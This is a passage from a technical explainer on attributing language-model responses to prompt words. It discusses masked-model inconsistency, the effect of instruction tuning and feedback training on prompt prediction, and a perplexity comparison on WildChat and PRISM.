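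IM's formula is only approximate when BERT fills the gaps. Here, both factors come from one joint distribution, so the average is exactly the explained model's own probability of the response when one token is unknown. A mismatch between two models, like the one that raised IM's score for "film", therefore cannot distort the result.

A masked language model's predictions for different gaps can also contradict each other, as Young, Chen and You (2023) show in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*. A left-to-right model specifies exactly as many free probabilities as a joint distribution over texts of a given length has. A masked model specifies far more, and its training does not force them to agree.

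To measure this, Young and colleagues took sets of four word pairs such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Eight conditional probabilities connect the words in such a set, and any seven determine the eighth. Across 7,431 sets, the eighth probability RoBERTa gave typically differed from the calculated one by a factor of more than two. This confirms the concern that a joint IM score for two words may depend on which gap BERT fills first. The order makes no difference with a left-to-right model. Consistent probabilities aren't necessarily accurate, however, and Young and colleagues note that even an untrained left-to-right model would pass this test.

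Removing the second model does not solve the problem with guessable words, and may make it worse for an audit. In the job reference example, a separate infiller's stereotype hid the effect of "she". If a language model both assessed the candidates and supplied the replacements, its own bias would help hide how it uses the pronoun.

### How well models predict prompts

The weights depend on how well the explained model predicts the words in a prompt, which assistants are not normally trained to do well. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes the usual practice of measuring the training error only on the response. This training changes the model's predictions for prompt words without correcting them. The paper found that giving the error on prompt words a low to moderate weight produced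 better models. Such models might also provide better weights for attribution.

Further training can make general text prediction worse. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of Llama 2 and OLMo trained with human feedback, which rewards responses that people rate highly. These versions predicted text less accurately than the models they were built from on all nine text collections, even those made up of chats with assistants. Retraining them on the same kind of text did not close the gap. On text they had generated, the feedback-trained models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the original models.

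Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested predictions of real users' messages and included the Llama model from the attribution experiments. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better:

| Perplexity on users' messages | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B before instruction tuning | 37.68 | 84.00 |
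| Llama 3.2 1B after instruction tuning | 26.08 | 35.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B trained to write users' messages | 8.30 | 18.58 |

WildChat and PRISM are collections of conversations between people and chatbots. PRISM is the fairer test because the specially trained model learned from other users' conversations in WildChat. On PRISM, its perplexity is still about half that of the instruction-tuned model, so a small model can learn to predict users much better than Llama's assistant version does.

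The untuned model did worse, so these results don't show that instruction tuning harmed the predictions. However, Naous and colleagues gave the assistant models detailed directions on how to imitate a user, and the attribution method doesn't. The format of the test probably matters too, because an untuned Llama with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 98.29 on WildChat, much worse than the smaller one. In the attribution experiments, Llama's responses to the Cassini prompt continue the quoted question, which suggests that it received plain text rather than a message marked as coming from a user. Marking the prompt as a user message could change both the response and the weights.

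Measuring how much information a word gave the explained model requires that model's own probabilities, even if they predict users' messages poorly. To estimate how the response would have differed if the user had written something else, however, the replacements must be ones that users would write. A model trained on users' messages could supply those, but this would bring back a separate infiller with its own training data.

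When a prompt is unusual, the model's own predictions can be a good reference or a misleading one. In the question about Einstein and Mars, likely replacements for "Mars" would be places he could have visited. With those replacements, a response pointing out that he never went there would be much less likely on average, so "Mars" should get a high score, which is correct if the model noticed the false premise.

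Suppose a user asks for "the captial of France" and the model answers "Paris". Most of the weight would probably go to the correct spelling, "capital", which leads to the same answer. The misspelt word would then score near zero, although the answer depends on it. The limit on guessable words does not apply here, because the model gave the exact word a low probability, but the model could still guess the word's meaning. If the whole prompt is unlike anything in the training data, the weights come from out-of-distribution inputs, because the model has to predict the rest of a strange text after every candidate.
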